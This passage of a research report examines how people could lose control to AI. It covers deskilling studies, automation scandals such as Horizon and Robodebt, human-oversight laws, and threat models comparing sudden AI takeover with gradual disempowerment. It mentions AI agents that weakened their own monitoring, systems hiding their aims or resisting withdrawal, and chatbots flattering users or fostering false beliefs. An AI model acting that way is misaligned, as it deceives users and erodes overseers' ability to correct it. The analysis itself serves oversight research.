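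Deskilling means that people lose a skill because a machine now does the work that kept them in practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. From then on, the date of the appointment determined whether the AI was switched on.

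The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The lower detection rate was still associated with the introduction of AI after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

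Critics have suggested other possible causes. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, largely because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that busier or more tired doctors may miss more. Osmani also doubts that someone with over 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may just have changed their habits.

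Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if chance had raised some of those rates in the first three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change, so there is no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

The results with the AI switched on are also hard to explain by deskilling alone. Doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although randomised trials have generally found that such systems increase detection. Deskilling may have been strong enough to cancel that benefit, or something else, such as workload, may have lowered detection in all the later examinations. The difference could also be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because regular exposure to it had made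 the doctors in those trials worse at finding adenomas without it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study. The review treats the result as an early signal because the study was not randomised and covered three-month periods in a single country.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

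| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group performed significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. But the experienced doctors are a weak test, because the AI never helped them and they may not have relied on it. The less experienced doctors benefited from it, but three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. All seven had also gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

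The two studies may both be right, because they tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their work without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is mainly a lapse of attention rather than a lasting loss of skill.

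If doctors were soon as good as before after losing their AI, a hospital could give it up permanently with only a temporary decline in performance. A sudden AI failure would still be a problem, because the doctors would be least attentive on the first day. A hospital that tested itself by running without AI for a weekend would probably also get worse results than it could expect after a month.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring because doctors' detection rates without AI held up over three years. Pedersen and colleagues reply that doctors' skills can change for many other reasons in that time. Any study long enough to detect slow deskilling has this problem, since it can't easily separate deskilling from everything else that happens in a career.

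Some evidence from other professions suggests that people forget skills after many years of automation. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they could no longer do several routine tasks.

Other people may never learn the skill. In an Anthropic trial that Scientific American also describes, 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the engineers with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was particularly wide on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI system's work. The result suggests that people can produce good work with AI without learning how to judge it, though one quiz after one task doesn't show what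 happens over a career.

Never learning a skill may be a more serious problem for oversight than forgetting it. An accountant who has forgotten a procedure can probably relearn it from old notes or a colleague, but an office where nobody ever learned it would first have to find a teacher. In an August 2026 position paper described by EconoTimes, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi warn that repeated approval requests may wear down users' attention, and that long use of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it. Rest might help a tired reviewer, but it wouldn't help one who had never learned to recognize mistakes.

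### Personal decisions

Programmers and doctors usually have colleagues, tests or managers who might catch a mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their husband may be the only person who sees the answer. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Mrinank Sharma and three co-authors, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

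Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. This differs from the definition of disempowerment at the start of this report, because someone could be mistaken about their marriage and still have money, a vote and a job. Losing a skill, such as a sailor forgetting how to steer by the stars after relying on satellite navigation, doesn't by itself count as situational disempowerment.

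The researchers filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, then had an AI model grade the rest from "none" to "severe" for three kinds of risk. The rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. | 1 in 1,300 |
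| Value judgements | The user relies on the AI to decide what is right and wrong. | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. Although severe cases are rare, 100 million such conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs.

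In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to someone they were attracted to. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis, and sometimes told them to wait three or four hours before sending a message. The users accepted the texts with few or no changes. They had asked for the scripts, so they were not passive victims of manipulation, but they seldom questioned what they got.

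These are rates of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what they did next. Someone who asks an AI to write a break-up message may have decided months ago and only want help with the wording. The researchers also couldn't follow the same person across conversations. The study doesn't establish whether these people would have decided better after talking to a friend.

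The researchers also found signs of actual harm, though much less often. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, a user seemed to have done something that went against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One typical reaction was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may not go back and tell the chatbot.

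Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. People may have become more willing to confide in an AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As the models improved, users may also have had fewer basic failures to complain about, which would make risky conversations a larger share of the rated ones. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the risk is growing among users in general.

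The severe cases make up at most about 1 conversation in 700, and most concern private life. Even if all of them involved real harm, they would not show that people are losing control of companies or governments. Users' ratings are more relevant to that question, because AI companies train their models on user feedback. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risk. They gave below-average ratings when they seemed to have acted against their own values on the AI's advice, but they still rated conversations favourably when they had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

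This lends some support to the scenario Davidson found more convincing than he expected, in which customers don't complain about AI that flatters them. But training doesn't have to follow the ratings so closely. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training. On 360 invented prompts, choosing the answers this model scored highest didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. Anthropic's training method apparently hadn't reproduced users' preference for such answers, but it did little to correct it.

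## Can institutions take back decisions they have automated?

A person who relies on a chatbot for decisions can go back to making them the same day. A tax office or benefits agency may find this much harder if it has dismissed the staff who used to decide and rewritten its rules to suit the software. Heavy delegation becomes loss of control when the institution can no longer reverse it. Governments haven't used modern AI long enough for us to know where that point lies, but public bodies have been automating decisions since the 1960s, and official inquiries have examined some of the failures in detail.

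### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed two Dutch public services. The officials who awarded student grants once had a great deal of discretion in judging each case. They estimated what a shopkeeper with poor accounts could afford to pay, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw a student arrive by car decided the student could do without a grant.

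The first computers, in the mid-1960s, mainly stored records and printed decisions. But a computer can print a standard letter only if officials have put the case into a standard category, which requires standard information. Each automated step therefore led the agency to formalise the step before it. By the early 1980s, officers were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in such detail that the agency no longer needed the officers' judgement. Clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected. From about 1996 the clerks' jobs began to disappear too, as students entered their own details and the system took income data from the tax authority.

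Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine. Under the new system, a camera photographed the number plate and a computer sent out a fixed fine. Drivers used to have a chance of paying less if they could prove that a road sign had been missing, but the new law didn't allow this. At first, the letters didn't include the collection agency's telephone number.

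Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to the system designers, lawyers and IT experts who turned the law into decision trees. When designers wrote the rules on students' travel expenses into the software, they had to choose one reading of the law, which a court later rejected. That reading had been applied to every student, while an official who misread the law would have affected only their own cases.

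Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when software fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors arose where the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much. Having a person approve what a computer proposes may therefore be worse than leaving the decision entirely to either one.

The Dutch agencies are good evidence for the gradual account. Politicians approved the laws and the spending on computers, but they never openly debated whether they wanted the result. A student could still object to a single decision and get it reversed. Few students would have wanted to go back to dealing with an official at a window, and reversing the whole arrangement would have meant hiring hundreds of caseworkers and replacing the 1986 law.

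### The Post Office and Horizon

Around September 1999, the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The independent postmasters who ran most branches were contractually liable for missing money. According to the first volume of findings from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, already knew that the software could show losses that had never happened. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they got the system.

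The Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. From 2000 to 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and their staff in England and Wales based on Horizon's figures, and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland continued for some years after that. BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at more than 900. Thousands of others paid the Post Office for losses that did not exist, and by mid-2025 about 10,000 people were eligible for redress. The inquiry heard of at least 13 suicides that may be connected with the scandal (Scottish Legal News, *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal*).

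Several things blocked correction. In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated and prosecuted these cases itself, so the organisation that depended on the software also decided whether to doubt it. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Many postmasters recall Post Office staff telling them that nobody else had a problem. Some postmasters formed an alliance in 2009, and about 555 eventually sued. In December 2019, twenty years after the first branches received the software, a High Court judge accepted their main arguments about it.

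In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, its current chair, Nigel Railton, said that the scandal "is not one event" and that many people made harmful choices over two decades. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that officials had settled 87% of claims and paid more than £1.7 billion by October 2026. The government had also announced an investigation into software that branches used before Horizon.

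The Post Office has had more difficulty ending its use of Horizon than ending its prosecutions. Branches were still running a version of the software in 2025. In June 2026 the Post Office put off signing a contract for new till software for the third time (Computer Weekly, *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time*, 2026). The American company OneView Commerce (2026) announced in August that it had won the contract.

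### Robodebt

Australia's welfare department had long compared the earnings people on benefits reported with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch used to be a reason for staff to investigate. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in July 2015, the department could treat a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the person showed otherwise.

The department used income averaging, which spread a person's income for the year evenly across every fortnight, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a tax year, then stop work to study and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. Under an invented rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the program would calculate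 an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and demand A$5,525, even though the student owes nothing.

An expert who advised the later inquiry wrote in The Conversation that this error was especially likely to affect students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Over four and a half years, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023).

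Before the Robodebt scheme began, government lawyers warned that it would need a change in the law. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, but the government kept the scheme until November 2019. Victims, public servants, community groups and legal experts raised concerns. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement from a government formed by the rival party, accuses ministers of dismissing or ignoring these concerns for almost five years.

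People who appealed against Robodebt decisions often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The tribunal did not publish those decisions, and they were not binding in other cases. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's upper level, which published its decisions, but it did not, and it kept sending letters to other people. The scheme ended only when a test case reached the Federal Court, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It also criticised the Ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*), which are supposed to catch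 such mistakes.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2004 and 2019, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A family could have to repay its entire benefit over a small mistake. In a hypothetical case, a parent who received €12,000 and couldn't document a €300 payment to the nursery would owe the full €12,000. Marriages broke up and families lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families.

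Software had a smaller role here. The tax office used a program to select applications for closer inspection, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. But people wrote and enforced the repayment rule. According to AP, a parliamentary committee found that even "an administrative error without malicious intent" could set off a fraud investigation. Digitisation and budget cuts also reduced access to help for people who struggled with the forms, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

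Parents and their lawyers objected for years. The national ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and two members of parliament and a few journalists kept asking questions. Dutch News (2023) wrote that parents could not appeal. Some did reach a court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court held that the law required full repayment. Ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges all contributed to the injustice, according to Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

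In trying to compensate victims of the benefits scandal, the finance ministry also paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, according to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, these payments total €600 million. Errors on this scale suggest that it is hard to establish years later what an institution should have decided.

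### Exposure after years of deference

The delays were long even though none of these systems was modern AI. Horizon was accounting software with bugs, Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic, and the Dutch tax office applied a harsh rule.

| Case | An early public warning | What the institution stopped | Delay | What stopping required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Postmasters complained from about 2000. | The Post Office stopped prosecuting in England and Wales in 2013, and lost in court in 2019. | 13 years for the prosecutions, 19 for the judgment | It had to give up a claim about its data. It kept the software. |
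| Robodebt | The public criticised the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. | The department stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. | 3 years | It had to give up revenue. |
| Dutch benefits | The ombudsman criticised the tax office in August 2017. | The court dropped the rule of full repayment in October 2019. | 2 years, after more than a decade of harm | Judges had to read the law differently. |

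Courts, parliaments and journalists exposed all three failures and ended the worst practices, which is some evidence that institutions can correct themselves. However, an official inquiry normally examines only failures that somebody has already exposed, so these cases can't show how many similar failures nobody has noticed.

People who fear erosion can cite the years in which staff deferred to the system, but much of this deference continued despite known problems. Employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office knew that Horizon made mistakes, and Australian officials had seen legal advice against Robodebt. Their leaders had reasons not to listen, such as money, reputation or a wish to look tough on fraud. Some critics of the gradual account rely on an honest AI adviser, but it would have told these institutions little they didn't already know.

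How much an institution needed the system each day also mattered. When Australia stopped sending letters, the only harm was a budget shortfall, and people on benefits were better off at once. But a post office can't serve customers without a working till. AI systems that pay benefits or schedule operations would be much more like the till, so an agency might have to keep one running for years after a court had found it unreliable.

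### If the investigators also used AI

The people who exposed these failures did not depend on the systems they were investigating. Postmasters knew what they had sold and banked, and lawyers could read the Australian statute without the welfare department's software. Future investigators may use AI for much of this work.

Capable AI models would help in some ways. A model could have compared thousands of postmasters' complaints in an afternoon and found that many described the same fault. It could have shown each Robodebt recipient where the calculation went wrong and drafted an appeal. Many people paid because they could not afford a lawyer or no longer had their payslips, and cheap legal help might have led to a test case years earlier.

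If a caseworker, a lawyer and an auditor all use the same AI model, they could all miss the same wrongful decisions. Suppose each misses 20% of wrongful decisions. All three would miss only 8 in 1,000 if their mistakes were unrelated, but could miss 200 in 1,000 if the model had the same blind spot in each job. A government could reduce this risk by requiring auditors to use a different AI supplier from the agency they audit, though models trained on similar data may still share mistakes.

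An agency that had replaced most of its staff with AI would also have fewer people who could later describe what happened. In Britain, a former Fujitsu engineer, Richard Roll, helped the postmasters' case by explaining that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Australian commission heard 115 witnesses, many of them public servants. An automated agency might keep far better records, but it would control access to them, and investigators would have to know what to ask for.

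Disputes over AI decisions would be harder for courts than the Horizon cases. A postmaster could at least argue that a sum was wrong, but someone whom an AI system had judged unlikely to repay a loan would have to dispute a prediction, possibly with help from a model that had made the same one. BCS and other organisations want the British government to review the presumption that computer evidence is accurate, and the justice ministry asked for evidence on the question in 2025.

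### Laws that require a person

Many governments respond to these worries by requiring a person to oversee the system. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it while it is in use can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it.

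These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, and its member states gave final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules for uses such as hiring and benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU delayed the rules partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies are meant to follow. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards.

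Article 14 would probably not have prevented the British or Australian scandal even if it had been in force there. The AI Act generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as Horizon and income averaging. Article 14 also concerns overriding or stopping a particular system, so an agency could comply fully and still have nobody who could do the work once the system was stopped.

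Keeping a person in the process may not improve decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found two problems. First, the evidence suggested that people can't do what the policies ask, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. The agency can blame the official who approved a decision, even though the official relied on software the agency chose.

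Walter (2023) similarly criticized the draft AI Act for ignoring human error in supervision, citing a 2022 laboratory experiment in which participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. The criticism was a little unfair, because Article 14 does require overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though warnings have not reliably prevented that bias in experiments.

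In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) finds that the White House's framework for AI policy and state bills across the United States include the same safeguard, a human reviewer at the end of the process. Spatola doubts that this keeps anyone accountable.

Green would put the main safeguard before an algorithm is used. An agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process and could refuse permission. Robodebt would have had trouble passing, because any reviewer who saw the legal advice could have asked why the government wasn't changing the law first. An agency that hid such advice might still get through, so reviewers would need the power to demand documents. They would also need to be able to reopen the question when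 a system changed. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, similarly want human oversight to surround the AI used in public benefits.

### Keeping withdrawal possible

In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis proposed several remedies that would suit AI. One was a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the rules when the result is plainly unjust. Such a clause might have spared many of the Dutch parents from repaying everything. Another was a guarantee that a member of staff will assess anyone's individual situation on request. They also wanted agencies to publish their decision trees, so that people could check them and challenge the designers' choices in court. Publication would help less with a large AI model, since even its developers can't tell from its code why it produced a given result.

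A right to contest decisions needs to affect more than one case at a time. Robodebt's victims could contest decisions, but the scheme continued after they won. A stronger rule might require an agency to either appeal publicly or stop using a method altogether once a tribunal has rejected it five times. Under that rule, the department would have faced this choice in 2017 instead of putting it off until 2019.

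An agency also needs people who can still do the work. Suppose it decides a million claims a year, each of which would take a person two hours. Staff could decide a random 1% of them without seeing the computer's answer, which would take 20,000 hours a year, or about 12 full-time employees. If a software update made 5% of decisions wrong, staff would find about ten errors in the 200 claims they checked in the first week. Occasional hand-kept accounts could have exposed Horizon's false losses in the same way. The method would not have exposed the Dutch scandal, because staff would have followed the same harsh rule as the computer.

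Those 12 people would also be the start of a replacement workforce. Processing all the claims by hand would take about 1,200 people. If each trained person can train two more every six months, the agency would have 972 after two years and more than enough six months later. Claimants can't wait that long for money, so the agency would still need the old software, or a simpler program, in the meantime.

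For decades, airlines have prepared pilots to take over from automation. Autopilots do most of the flying, but pilots regularly rehearse engine failures and other emergencies in a simulator, usually every six months in Europe. In 2013, after finding more errors in manual flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions allowed.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how people can fail when they suddenly have to take over from an automated system. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had control of an aircraft that could still fly, but they raised the nose until the wings lost lift, and did not recognise what was happening. The plane hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators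 recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude.

Aviation has advantages that a benefits office lacks. Regulators require the same training at every airline, so no airline can undercut its rivals by dropping it. A crash is impossible to overlook, and pilots share the danger with their passengers. Even so, airlines can't give up automation altogether. In much of the busiest airspace, planes fly with so little vertical distance between them that each normally needs a working automatic system to hold its altitude.

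Practice also has to cover the right skills. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. At a benefits agency, filling in the form correctly is the equivalent of handling the aircraft. Its 12 employees would also need regular practice with difficult claims, such as one from a shopkeeper who has never kept proper accounts.

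## What evidence would tell a gradual path from a sudden one

People who argue about how humanity might lose control to AI mostly cite numbers of users, benchmark scores and reports of misbehaving agents, nearly all of which are consistent with more than one view. They rarely have figures on how well an organization could manage without its software. A benefits agency could measure this every year if it kept 12 people in practice at working without the software.

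### What each view predicts

Supporters of the four views have not agreed on a list of predictions, so this table infers one from their arguments.

| What to observe | Sudden takeover | Loss through ordinary adoption | Slow dependence, then collapse | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How autonomy grows across model releases | Fast, and faster once AI does AI research | At any pace, as long as it keeps growing | At any pace, with more services relying on the same systems | Fast in the laboratory, slowly at work |
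| Whether attempts to withdraw AI succeed | Yes, until a system is strong enough to resist | Less and less often, because withdrawing costs too much | Planned attempts may succeed, but sudden outages do more damage each year | Yes, at a price institutions will pay |
| Whether systems hide their aims | Yes, and the strongest hide them best | They need not | They need not in Kasirzadeh's version, but some do in Christiano's | Sometimes, and developers catch them |
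| Whether small failures lead to correction | Developers fix the failures they can see | Yes, but the fixes often remove people | Each fault gets fixed while spare capacity shrinks | Yes, through laws, insurers and lost customers |
| How people's share of income and decisions moves | Little change before the takeover | Both fall for years | Skills and backups fall more than income does | People move into supervising, and keep the decisions that matter |

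The first row is the least useful for telling the views apart. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even incremental progress would be enough to disempower people, so neither slow nor fast progress is evidence against their view. The row on withdrawal is much more useful, because each view implies a different outcome when people try to switch AI off.

Two views can also be right at once. In Duvenaud's mixture of gradual and sudden loss, the evidence in the last row would fit ordinary adoption until the week of a coup.

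### Why most current data fit every view

People are delegating more to AI, as predicted by those who expect a gradual path. But more delegation would also help a system that was planning a sudden takeover, since misusing access that people have granted is easier than breaking in. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect delegation to rise.

A short calculation shows how little such evidence can settle. Suppose someone thinks a gradual path and a sudden one are equally likely, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Each new observation changes the odds according to this rule:

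new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the path is gradual ÷ its probability if the path is sudden)

Suppose companies hand AI a larger share of their office work next year. Someone who starts out thinking the gradual and sudden paths equally likely might give this a probability of 0.9 on the gradual view and 0.8 on the sudden one. Seeing it happen would move their odds to 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1 to 1 in favour of a gradual path, which raises its probability from 50% to 53%.

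Suppose that within five years several governments order agencies to stop using AI systems that have passed every test for hidden aims. The agencies try, but within a month they are using the systems again because nobody can do the work without them. This might have a probability of 0.4 on the gradual view but only 0.05 on the sudden view, because on that view a crisis is expected before agencies become so dependent. If the two views started at even odds, the odds would now be 8 to 1 in favor of the gradual view, a probability of 89%.

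The second observation is less likely than the first on both views, but it is far more informative, because the strength of evidence depends only on the ratio of its probabilities on the two views. It would take about 18 independent observations of the first kind to move the odds as far. ChatGPT's user numbers, its subscription revenue and the share of code that AI writes are not independent, since they largely reflect the same growth.

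If five years passed without any such failed withdrawals, the odds would instead move to about 1.6 to 1 in favour of a sudden path. These probabilities are invented. Someone who didn't expect a takeover before 2040 might give the failed withdrawals a probability of 0.2 on the sudden view, and observing them would then move the odds only to 2 to 1 in favour of a gradual path.

Reports of bad behaviour, like figures on delegation, can fit either path. The OpenAI agents that weakened their own monitoring may or may not have had hidden aims. Testers who approve most dangerous commands would be poor guards against both a scheming system and a harmless one that was gradually taking over their work. The Horizon and Robodebt scandals didn't involve modern AI, so they are weak evidence about which path it would take.

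### How smoothly AI has improved

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of AI's autonomy, the time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

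Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had already calculated a tenfold rate, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figures do not yet show this slowdown. Growth has therefore sped up once, and has since been fast but fairly regular.

Results for single models can make the trend look much less regular. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later that seemed far too low, because Claude Opus 4.5 had managed about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, about 12. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the 95% confidence interval for the newer model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the increase could have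 been almost nothing or more than tenfold. The 27 hours reported in November was close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

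It's also unclear whether equal multiples represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the wider point that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not whether the difference is small or large.

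The same caution applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months' progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. Computers can check answers in those two subjects, which makes it easier to train models on them. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

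METR's newer tests suggest that AI models still fall short on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. If that continues, laboratories will still need human researchers, which would slow the self-improvement that the fastest takeover scenarios depend on.

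### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

The strongest evidence for a coming sudden break is METR's study of Anthropic in October 2026. METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

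Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Google reached a different conclusion about itself in the same month. The first finding in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The second is that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people stay involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google's internal index of capability had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in late November the head of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a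 major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both companies could be right about their own pace. Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research, or it may have put more computing power into the same methods. Companies also have different reasons to report a fast or slow pace.

Data on ordinary work inside the laboratories favour the sceptics. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. The benchmarks imply that by September the best models could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the task length for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times that at Google (about 9 minutes). Naam's critics object that some of the real tasks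 may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Even if those objections explained a tenfold difference, a large gap would remain.

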